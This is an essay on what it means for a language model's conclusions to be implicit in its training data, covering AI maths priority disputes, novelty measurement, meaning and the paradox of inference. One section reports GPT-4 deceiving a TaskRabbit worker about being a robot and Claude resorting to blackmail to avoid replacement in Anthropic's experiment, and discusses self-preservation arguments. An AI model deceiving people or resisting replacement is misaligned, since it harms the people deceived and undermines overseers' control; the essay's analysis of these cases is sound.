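# What it means for a model's conclusion to be already implicit in its training data

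## What the phrase is used to claim

A large language model is a computer program that learns to generate text from an enormous body of examples, its training data. When such a model proves a theorem, solves a puzzle or threatens somebody, people often respond that the result was already in the training data, or at least implicit in it. They use this response to settle very different questions: who deserves credit for a discovery, whether the model reasoned its way to an answer, and whether an alarming trait is really the model's own. Logicians know an older version of this puzzle, in which the premises of a valid argument seem to contain its conclusion already, yet people often learn things from valid arguments.

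The broadest version of the claim, that models can produce nothing beyond their data, is less widely accepted than it was. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalled in Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that only a year earlier people had suspected a fundamental obstruction of this kind. People still make narrower versions of the claim constantly.

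### Denying novelty, reasoning and traits

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra, a model it was still developing. One of them concerned groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them. Astra answered a long-standing question by constructing a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain faithful way. The result at first stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge. After reading the proof as he would have read a human's, he told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that it was less novel than it had looked, because the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Another of the ten results improved an estimate of how tightly balls can pack in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument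 that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, and Miller called the uncredited use of that argument research misconduct.

Miller said that one step of the proof was already in print. Fournier-Facio said that all the ingredients were, though nobody had put them together. Neither said that anyone had published the theorem itself.

Sometimes a model's apparent discovery has already been published in full. In November 2026 Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, announced that his AI agents had found an unreported Maya site in NASA's lidar data, which are laser measurements of the ground taken from the air. The archaeologist Sarah Parcak replied that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site, and Miotti conceded, as Tangermann reported in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (2026). Estrada-Belli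 was therefore first, but this doesn't establish whether the models behind the agents had trained on his work, since the agents had the lidar data and could have found the site there.

Conversely, an unpublished finding may have reached the developer anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that 950 Claude agents had found an uncatalogued repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen scientist, answered that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with the model, which Anthropic denies, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). This dispute is about where information went,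 which is a matter of fact.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, makes a general version of the charge. He argues that when a generative model's output is good, the credit usually belongs to the source material, and that when the output is truly novel, it goes beyond that material, which for factual questions is called hallucination. The Decoder reported the argument in *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. The argument has force against a model that cannot check its own work, which is Sutton's target, but much less against a novel proof that somebody has verified.

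A second use of the phrase is to deny that the model reasoned. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus restates an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise reliably only within the distribution of their training data, roughly the range of cases it covers. On this view, a correct answer inside that range is weak evidence of reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) disputes that these steps answer Marcus's argument, as they may appear to. The paper asks whether the prompt and the steps together lead logically to the solution or only shift the probabilities of the words that come next. It leaves aside whether the steps resemble human thought.

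This is a complaint about how the model reached its conclusion, and either it or the complaint about novelty can be true without the other. A student who has seen a proof in a textbook may still be able to derive it, and a lucky guess can be new to everyone but involve no reasoning.

Third, the phrase is used to explain away a trait that a model shows. While testing GPT-4, researchers had it hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a captcha. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds little to fear in this, because the researchers had supplied the plan and a false name, and the internet is full of accounts of the trouble captchas cause people with poor sight, which made the excuse statistically likely. *Is AI really trying to escape human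 control and blackmail people?* similarly argues that models that resist shutdown learned from decades of science fiction about rebellious machines, and that their behaviour is no more surprising than murder plots from a model trained on detective novels.

Anthropic explains its own model's behavior in much the same way but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and resorted to blackmail when it learned of a plan to replace it. The company now thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, and it proposes further training on stories about AIs that behave well. The journalists treat the behavior's origin in the data as a reason not to worry,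 while Anthropic treats it as the cause of a fault that needs fixing. Anthropic's view is the better one, because blackmail does the same damage wherever the model learned it.

Another explanation gives the science-fiction stories a smaller role. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to reach the goals people give it, even if nobody gives it survival as a goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not work like this, and that someone sent for a cup of coffee, for example, does not start by amassing resources. The phrase "it was in the training data" covers both explanations. If Hinton is right, a model could derive self-preservation from premises that never mention it, whereas on the science-fiction account it imitates something that its data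 contain many times over.

### Data, weights and prompts

Part of the confusion comes from how developers make these models, which Millière and Buckner summarize in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network makes smaller errors on its examples. In the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text collection that often runs to trillions of words. This produces a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model conversations and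 answers that people have ranked. Many also have the model practise on tasks with checkable answers and adjust the weights according to the results. "Training data" here means all of this material, including the practice results, which need not be written by humans.

The phrase tends to merge three claims: that a conclusion is in the data, that it is in the weights, and that it is reachable by a prompt, meaning that some input will get the model to produce it.

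Much of what is in the data never gets into the weights. Latent Space's *Information Theory for Language Models* cites a finding that GPT-type models memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters can memorise about 45 gigabytes. A trillion English words take up around six terabytes as plain text, more than a hundred times as much. Compressing the text narrows the gap, but training still has to discard a great deal. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* treats this loss as useful, because keeping only an approximate summary of the data lets the model generalise to cases the data do not include.

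An output also doesn't prove that its text was in the training data. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines an author who types in the first half of a published article, gets back the second half word for word, and concludes that the developer trained on the article. That may be right, but the same passages might instead have appeared in the training data as quotations on other pages. In that case, whether the article was "included" depends on what counts as inclusion.

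Whether a model reaches a conclusion can depend on the prompt. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model already on sale. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, Ma's hints amounted to little more than telling the model that a disproof existed, asking for some profound ideas and asking it to pursue one. So the older model could already produce the disproof, given a prompt that nobody had thought to write. But the hint that a disproof existed was itself information, because someone who knows that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it.

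Reasoning about the weights can lead to a different mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This is the argument that because developers trained a model to predict words, it only predicts words and so cannot reason. The argument treats the training objective as a full description of the system. Quanta Magazine's remark that chatbots are machines for producing statistically likely words comes close to this fallacy. The remark is true of the training objective, but it doesn't explain how the network picks those words.

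### What a claim of implicitness has to specify

People draw conclusions from information in three main ways. In deduction, they draw a conclusion that cannot be false if the premises are true. In induction, they extend a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones, and can be wrong even when every observation is correct. In abduction, they infer the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence.

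A claim that something is implicit needs to make clear which of these is in play, and two further things besides. The full form is as follows:

> Conclusion *C* is implicit in data *D* relative to a relation *R*, a reasoner with resources *B*, and background assumptions *K*.

The relation might be that *D* states *C*, entails it, or gives it inductive or abductive support. The resources *B* are the time, memory and number of steps available to the person or machine doing the reasoning. The background *K* is everything the reasoner brings that *D* lacks, such as arithmetic, definitions, or the expectation that the future will resemble the past. An extraction procedure is any actual method of getting from *D* to *C*, and it uses up some of *B* and draws on some of *K*. If there is no limit on the procedure, any conclusion is implicit in any data, because the procedure can supply whatever the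 data lack.

The claim has no fixed truth value until someone specifies *R*, *B* and *K*. For example, the earlier literature did not state Astra's theorem about groups, but given standard group theory it did entail the theorem, as it would entail any theorem of the subject. Whether the theorem was derivable from the papers of 2016 and 2019 with modest effort depends on whose effort is meant, and Scientific American attributed Astra's success to superhuman patience. Another Scientific American report describes AI proofs of conjectures that were "always within reach but somehow never grasped by humans". Whether a proof is within reach depends on *B*, and a proof can be within reach of a machine that tries thousands of combinations but not of a mathematician with a month to spare.

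### A toy corpus

Real training data are too large to inspect by eye, so it helps to have a corpus small enough to hold in the head. Suppose a model's entire data consist of eight sentences about an invented bridge:

1. Ingrid Lind designed the Tarn Bridge.
2. The bridge has two spans, one of 140 metres and one of 95 metres.
3. In each of the sixty springs since the bridge opened, the river has flooded the eastern approach road.
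4. Lind took a fee of 9,000 crowns for the design.
5. Lind took no fee for the design.
6. Lind refused to buy safety nets for the builders, and three of them fell to their deaths.
7. At the opening dinner Abel, Berg, Cole, Dahl, Ek, Falk, Gran, Holm, Iversen and Lind filled a row of ten seats, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right.
8. Ek sat at one end; Ek sat somewhere to the right of Lind; Cole sat next to Ek; Holm sat next to Cole; Iversen sat next to Holm; exactly one guest sat between Lind and Abel; Abel sat somewhere to the right of Lind; Berg sat next to Lind; Falk sat somewhere to the left of Berg; Dahl sat somewhere to the right of Abel; Gran did not sit next to Falk; Gran did not sit next to Dahl.

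Now take six candidate conclusions:

- The designer: Ingrid Lind designed the Tarn Bridge.
- The spans: together the two spans measure 235 metres.
- The seating order: from left to right sat Falk, Berg, Lind, Gran, Abel, Dahl, Iversen, Holm, Cole and Ek.
- The flood: the river will flood the eastern approach road next spring.
- The fee: Lind was paid for designing the bridge.
- The nets: Lind was wrong to refuse the safety nets.

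The corpus contains the name of the bridge's designer verbatim, but the total length of the spans takes one addition to work out. A sum like this can still be new. The writer Andy Masley combines the cost of renovating Union Station with the price of avocado toast, and remarks that probably nobody had held the resulting belief before. Masley suspects that people who deny that AI can create new knowledge mean new concepts, and the length of a bridge is not a new concept.

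The corpus entails the seating order just as strictly as it entails the length, but deriving the order takes a different kind of work. Ten guests can sit in 3,628,800 orders. Ek sat at an end and to the right of Lind, so Ek had seat 10, which puts Cole in 9, Holm in 8 and Iversen in 7. Dahl sat to the right of Abel, and Abel two places to the right of Lind, so Lind had seat 1, 2 or 3. If Lind had seat 1, Berg had seat 2, which left no seat to the left for Falk. If Lind had seat 2, Abel had seat 4 and Berg had to take seat 3 to leave seat 1 for Falk. That put Gran and Dahl side by side in 5 and 6, which sentence 8 forbids. So Lind had seat 3, Abel 5 and Dahl 6. Berg in seat 4 would have left Falk and Gran side by side in seats 1 and 2, so Berg had seat 2, Falk seat 1 and Gran seat 4. All twelve constraints are necessary, because without any one of them at least one other order fits. A reader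 who can add but cannot keep a supposition in mind while testing it will work out the length of the spans but not the seating order.

Sixty years of evidence supports the flood forecast but doesn't guarantee it. The forecast also depends on the assumption that the river and the road stay much as they were. If the town built a flood wall last summer, the forecast may fail even though every sentence in the corpus is still true.

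In sentence 6, Lind refuses the nets and three builders die. To conclude from this that Lind did wrong, a reasoner has to add two assumptions that are not in the eight sentences. These are the factual assumption that nets would probably have saved the builders and the moral assumption that their lives mattered more than the cost.

Sentences 4 and 5 contradict each other about the fee. A reasoner might drop one of them or look for an explanation that fits both, such as that Lind took the money and later gave it back. But in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, including those about the flood and the nets and the claim that the bridge is made of glass. The verdicts above on the other five conclusions therefore hold only if sentences 4 and 5 are left out.

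## Conclusions the data already state

In the simplest sense, a conclusion is in the training data when some passage states it, in the same words or different ones. The Tarn Bridge corpus names the bridge's designer, so a model that writes "The designer of the Tarn Bridge was Ingrid Lind" has added nothing to it. Anyone can check this because the corpus is only eight sentences long. Researchers need a search method to check a corpus of trillions of words, and their answer can depend on which method they use.

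### Searching for a match

The simplest method is to check whether each word sequence of a chosen length, say five words, in the model's output occurs in the training data. McCoy and colleagues measured novelty this way in their 2023 RAVEN study and found that models produce some sequences that their data lack. But shared wording is a poor guide to shared content. The sentence about the designer shares no run of four words with the corpus, so at that length it counts as entirely new. "It is false that Ingrid Lind designed the Tarn Bridge" contains the corpus's whole first sentence but contradicts it.

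Searching by meaning copes better with paraphrase. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from passages of text, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, used embeddings to turn the usual question round. Most earlier work asked which training examples an output came from. They looked for outputs that have no close match anywhere in the data, and counted those as novel. Their procedure has five steps:

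1. Cut the whole training corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an embedding for each chunk.
2. Compute an embedding for the model's output and retrieve the 100 chunks nearest to it.
3. Cut the output and the retrieved chunks into smaller pieces, and compare these with a slower and more exact program that works token by token. For each piece of the output, keep the score of its best match.
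4. Divide that score by the number of tokens in the piece, since longer pieces score higher automatically.
5. Put a human-written text from outside the corpus through the same steps, and divide the output's scores by the human text's average score. The median of these ratios is the result.

A ratio below 1 means the output is less similar to the training data than the human text is. The paper mostly reports the ratio minus 1, so 0 means equal similarity and −0.1 means 10 per cent less.

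The test needs a model's complete training text, which leading developers do not publish, so Davydov and colleagues ran it on SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. Given the first 1,000 tokens of a human-written document, SmolLM wrote continuations about as far from the training data as the human's own, while SmolLM2's were slightly closer. With no document to continue, all the models wrote text that was closer to their training data than human writing was, although the gap mostly narrowed as the texts grew longer.

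They also scored answers to test questions, keeping only correct ones so that nonsense would not count as novel. On school mathematics problems, the models' answers were about as close to the data as the reference answers, presumably because such problems often have only one sensible solution. On factual questions, most models' answers scored as more novel than the references. Among the SmolLM2 models, the instruction-tuned models scored as more novel than the base models, and the 360-million-parameter models scored as more novel than the 1.7-billion-parameter ones. The most likely reason smaller models scored as more novel is that larger models memorise more.

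One of the paper's examples shows that a "novel" output may still repeat common knowledge. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the SmolLM2 base model answered that it is not harmful. This answer scored 3.88, which makes it far closer to the training data than the reference answer. The instruction-tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system and advised against swallowing it, especially for people with digestive conditions. Its answer scored −0.49, which makes it roughly half as similar to the data as the reference, yet parents have given children this warning for generations. The paper counts both answers as correct, although they nearly contradict each other. Part of the problem is that the score is relative to a human text, which can itself repeat common knowledge. An output that is further from the data than the human text may therefore still state something the data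 contain.

A close match can also mislead. Suppose someone adds the sentence "The two spans total 235 metres" to the Tarn corpus. A model that then gives the total may have copied it or added 140 to 95, and the answer looks the same either way. The direct way to find out is to remove the sentence, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this passage by passage takes too much computation for a large model, and the mathematical shortcuts that estimate the effect are fragile. As Davydov and colleagues acknowledge, their test does not measure influence.

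### Three disputes over priority

When people argue about whether a model or a person reached a conclusion first, they need to know where the earlier statement appeared and how it could have reached the model. It may have been in the training data, the model may have found it by searching while it worked, or a user may have typed it into a conversation, which becomes training data only if the developer trains on it.

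In the first dispute, the statements were in published papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Paul Erdős's problems as open or solved. Another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, had been using ChatGPT to check the literature and tried it on one of these problems. "It just told me there was a reference," Sawhney told Scientific American. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently left an academic post temporarily to work at OpenAI, then used the model to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

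The claim became exaggerated as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bubeck wrote on 12 October 2025 that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" one problem by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, falsely announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post, and Particle News' *openai retracts gpt 5 erds breakthrough claims after backlash* adds that OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had located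 existing papers.

The columnist Olson (2025) went further in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writing that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own. That is hard to reconcile with Sawhney's account, in which the model pointed to its source. An executive made the false claim of originality. GPT-5 may also have been trained on some of the papers, but that would not change who solved the problems first.

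Epoch AI warns that published solutions to the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, its test built on 68 Erdős problems, may enter the training data of later models. This matters for judging what those models can do. A proof that appears nowhere in the literature when one model finds it may be in the next model's data, so a claim that "the data" state a conclusion has to name the model.

The August 2026 dispute over OpenAI's ten results is a harder case because the earlier papers contained steps of the proofs but not the theorems. OpenAI first announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio objected that the papers of 2016 and 2019 showed that work on the group theory question had not stalled. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote both papers, nonetheless called the new result "creative and at the same time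 elementary". Scientific American reported that OpenAI corrected the wording of its announcement. Fournier-Facio blamed the company's publicity and thought that its mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the technical paper.

Miller's complaint concerns the ball-packing proof. If he is right that it uses the argument of his 2016 paper, OpenAI should have cited him even if Astra found the argument independently, because mathematicians credit a published step even when they have rediscovered it. A literature search like the one GPT-5 did for Sawhney might have found the paper before the proof was published. Miller also said that OpenAI was overriding other people's work "in a deliberate way". That claim needs further evidence that somebody at the company knew of the overlap and let it stand. Astra probably trained on the paper, given its age, but that would not establish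 what anyone at OpenAI knew.

In the third dispute, nobody had published the earlier finding. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery that Claude made "autonomously", with only high-level direction from scientists. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. The new system, found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, has a similar layout: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats.

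*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier papers on the subject.

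According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, Mestre's team in Copenhagen came across the enzymes in 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. According to the summary of Martínez Ron's report, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026), however, Mestre described the whole system in 2022. The team had published none of it, and used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre suspected that later models had trained on what the team shared. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

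If that reply is accurate, the Copenhagen findings could not have reached Claude through its training on conversations, and the agent's literature search could not have found them either. Claude could have learned of the enzyme itself, since Anthropic concedes that earlier studies had identified it. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because the repeats are visible in DNA that both groups could examine. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". But outsiders have only Anthropic's word about what Claude trained on. The record of the agent's steps can't show whether the discovery was independent, since it would look much the same if something learned in training had drawn the agent's attention to the repeats.

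Some biologists also dispute what counts as the discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is finding out what the system does. Anthropic does not yet know what this one does. On that view, neither group has made the discovery, and they are disputing only who noticed the pattern first.

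### New text with borrowed meaning

Even where no earlier text states what a model writes, a sceptic can say that the model has only rearranged other people's meanings. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald develop this position, which they call bibliotechnism, and then challenge it. On this view, language models are a technology for passing on human writing, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs or intentions of their own.

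A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because a person once wrote the name and the copy was causally derived from that page. Its meaning is derivative, whereas the biographer's is basic. Models, however, also write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how such sentences can have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a crude program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is false and may be new, but it means something because the program took the words from human text and preserved their structure.

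If a program that draws single words at random prints a sensible sentence, that is an accident. Language models differ, they argue, because they reliably carry intelligibility over from the data to the output. They write intelligible text, and would very probably write gibberish if they had trained on gibberish. Carrying over grammar alone wouldn't be enough, since a grammatical sentence can still make no sense. A new sentence therefore doesn't prove that the model means anything by it.

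New names are a problem for this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the reference can't have come from there. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but did not establish how reliably they do it.

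A defender of bibliotechnism could look elsewhere for a person who gives the name its reference. The people who gave feedback during training are one candidate, but models trained without feedback could probably do the task too. The developers might have intended the output to be meaningful, just as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to mean temperatures that nobody has thought of. But a different team might build an identical model only to calculate the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if that model's words meant nothing. The reference can't depend entirely on the user either, since a randomly generated prompt might happen to ask for the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is a more promising candidate, although a reader can also make sense of letters formed by chance in the sand.

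One suggestion is that it is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing so explains its behaviour well. On that view, this is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. The strength of this evidence depends on how far one accepts interpretationism, and on intuitions about imaginary models and prompts that a defender of bibliotechnism need not share.

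The two examples differ in what the training data contain, whatever one concludes about intentions. The facts about Marion Starlight are facts about Robespierre under a new name, and any good biography of him contains them. But if a model draws a castle, names one of its towers and correctly writes that this tower is the taller one, no earlier text can have contained that fact, because the tower did not exist.

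## Conclusions the data entail

Even when no passage in the training data states a conclusion, a sceptic can still say that the data entail it, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the data are true. The Tarn Bridge corpus, for example, entails the combined length of the spans and the seating order. Logicians have defined entailment more exactly than anything else "implicit" might mean. But treating everything the data entail as already implicit in them also seems to imply that nobody ever learns anything from a proof.

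### The paradox of inference

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave this problem its usual form in a logic textbook of 1934. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, quotes their argument, which comes to this:

1. A valid inference has a conclusion that its premises already contain.
2. A useful inference has a conclusion that is new.
3. Nothing that the premises already contain is new.
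4. So no inference is both valid and useful.

Anyone who thinks that proofs are useful has to reject one of the premises or find a word that changes meaning between them. The obvious candidates are "contain" and "new".

John Stuart Mill had already raised this worry in *A System of Logic* (1843), in a chapter reproduced on the website Logic Museum. He was discussing syllogisms, short arguments such as "All men are mortal; the Duke of Wellington is a man; so the Duke of Wellington is mortal". Mill agreed with critics that such an argument begs the question, since nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while still in doubt about the Duke, who was alive at the time. Yet he also thought it obvious that people reach new truths by general reasoning. Richard Whately, the best-known English logician of the day, had said that reasoning unfolds what is wrapped up in the premises. Mill replied that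 this did not resolve the real difficulty of how a few definitions and axioms could have the whole of geometry wrapped up in them.

Mill answered that the inference happens earlier. People see that John, Thomas and many others have died, infer that everyone will, and write down "All men are mortal" as a record of that inference. When they later apply the sentence to the Duke, they are only interpreting that record.

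Edward Buckner, who introduces the chapter for the website, calls Mill's argument astonishingly bad. An examiner who has marked anonymous papers can be certain that all the candidates passed without knowing that Susan was a candidate. "Susan passed" follows from two premises, and Mill considers only one of them. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, in an article that Buckner (2007) also reproduces, accepts Mill's charge only where the general premise is a mere list. Sentence 3 of the Tarn corpus is close to a list, because it reports floods in sixty particular springs. Whoever wrote it needed a record of the twelfth spring, and so learns nothing by deducing that the road flooded that year. Whoever wrote sentence 8, by contrast, could have collected the twelve seating constraints from different guests and still not known who sat in seat 4.

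According to the October 1843 review of Mill's book in Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine, Whately held that the objection Mill raises to syllogisms counts equally against all reasoning. That seems right, since Cohen and Nagel's version of the objection applies to any valid inference.

### How much a conclusion adds

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the idea of containment a number. In the theory that Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, set out, a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. Their measure is

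> inf(*A*) = −log₂ *p*(*A*)

where *p*(*A*) is the probability of *A* before any evidence comes in. If all the possible cases are equally likely, *p*(*A*) is simply the share of them in which *A* is true. A sentence that rules out half the cases carries one bit.

Suppose someone asks which of two dinner guests, Dahl and Ek, arrived late. Perhaps only Dahl was late, only Ek was, both were, or neither was, and we assume these four cases are equally likely. The argument is "Dahl or Ek was late; Dahl was not late; therefore Ek was late", where "or" includes the case where both were late.

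| Who was late | Dahl or Ek was late | Dahl was not late | Both premises | Ek was late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | true | false | false | true |
| Only Dahl | true | false | false | false |
| Only Ek | true | true | true | true |
| Neither | false | true | false | false |
| **Information** | 0.415 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Together, the premises leave one case out of four, so they carry −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. This is more than the 1.415 bits found by adding what each carries alone. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted results of this kind, and gave an example in which two sentences that carry one bit each carry six together, because together they leave only one possibility.

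The conclusion carries one bit on its own, but what matters is how much it adds for someone who already has the premises. Carnap and Bar-Hillel calculate this by subtracting the information in the premises from the information in the premises and conclusion together, which here gives 2 − 2 = 0. The result is zero for every valid inference, because an entailed conclusion is true in all the cases the premises leave open and so rules out none of them.

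If all 3,628,800 seating orders are equally likely at first, the constraints provide about 21.8 bits of information, because they rule out all but one. Writing down the remaining order adds 0 bits. Adding 140 to 95 also adds 0 bits, although most people would find it much easier than working out the seating order.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information on their theory, though in some other sense it might carry a lot for some people. They suggested thinking of their measure as the information a sentence gives to an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. Someone who says that a theorem was implicit in the literature because the literature entailed it is making a claim about this receiver. The claim may well be true, but no mathematician or model reads the literature as this receiver would.

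Many philosophers found it hard to accept that deduction yields no new information. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problems about induction a scandal of philosophy. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) quote the passage in *The enduring scandal of deduction*. Hintikka imagined a clever first-year student who is told this and asks what logic and mathematics are for. He thought nobody had a good answer.

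Logicians have proved that, for arguments that use "all" and "some" together with relations such as "sits next to", no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. So there is no general method for calculating how much information such sentences carry, and Hintikka thought a measure that people cannot calculate was close to absurd. Hintikka proposed a second measure, which can grow during a proof, but it still gives zero for arguments as simple as the one about Dahl and Ek.

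D'Agostino thinks we can learn something even from these simple arguments. A table like the one above can always show whether such an argument is valid, but the number of rows doubles with every new basic sentence, and thirty sentences require more than a billion rows. No known method avoids this kind of growth in all cases, and if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can check every argument in time polynomial in its length. A person or machine can therefore have all the premises and still take a very long time to work out whether the conclusion follows.

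The ideal receiver also appears in theories of knowledge. In a common model, a person knows whatever is true in every possible situation that their knowledge leaves open. Since all of these situations obey the laws of logic, the person also knows everything that follows from what they know. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. An answer on Philosophy Stack Exchange gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians had already accepted the axioms, so on this model they learned nothing when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem. In fact, until 1995 they could rationally accept the axioms and still doubt the theorem.

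### What a reasoner gains

The most direct reply to Cohen and Nagel is that "contain" describes how sentences are related, while "new" describes what a person knows. Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, says that propositions imply and people infer. Someone can therefore learn something by drawing a conclusion that the premises contain but nobody has yet drawn. Sagüillo adds that logical omniscience rests on the same confusion in reverse. In that model of knowledge, everybody already knows whatever the premises contain, whereas Cohen and Nagel's argument is that nobody can learn it.

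This seems only to move the novelty elsewhere, and some philosophers have concluded that it is therefore only psychological. Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that Pythagoras's theorem adds nothing objectively new to the postulates of geometry, although it may surprise people who had not noticed that the postulates contain it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that this view hides the scandal of deduction instead of resolving it. They have a point, because a hard logic problem is difficult for any reasoner with limited time, including a computer, and not just for one inattentive person.

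According to D'Agostino, the error lies in an unstated assumption that if the meanings of words like "or" and "not" guarantee a conclusion, anyone who has the information in the premises also has the information in the conclusion. The usual definitions of these words specify when sentences are true, but not what information anyone actually has and can use.

The logician Gottlob Frege accepted that conclusions are contained in definitions but denied that this made deduction pointless. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he wrote that they are contained as plants are in their seeds, not as beams are in a house. He was thinking of fruitful definitions, whose consequences nobody can survey in advance. In the Tarn corpus, the designer's name is like a beam, because a reader only has to look to find it, while the seating order is more like a plant. The metaphor is helpful, but it gives no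 way to tell how much deduction a given conclusion requires.

Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, explains a conflict that Michael Dummett saw in justifying deduction. For deduction to be legitimate, recognising the premises as true must already accomplish everything needed to recognise the conclusion as true. For it to be useful, people must be able to recognise the premises as true without having recognised the conclusion. One of Dummett's favourite examples was Leonhard Euler's proof that no walk could cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Anyone could have checked this by listing the possible routes, but Euler found a shorter way. The bridges joined four pieces of land, each with an odd number of bridges. A walker who passes through a piece of land uses its bridges in pairs, one to arrive and one to leave, so a piece with an odd number has to be where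 the walk starts or ends. A walk has only one start and one end, so at most two of the four pieces could meet this condition.

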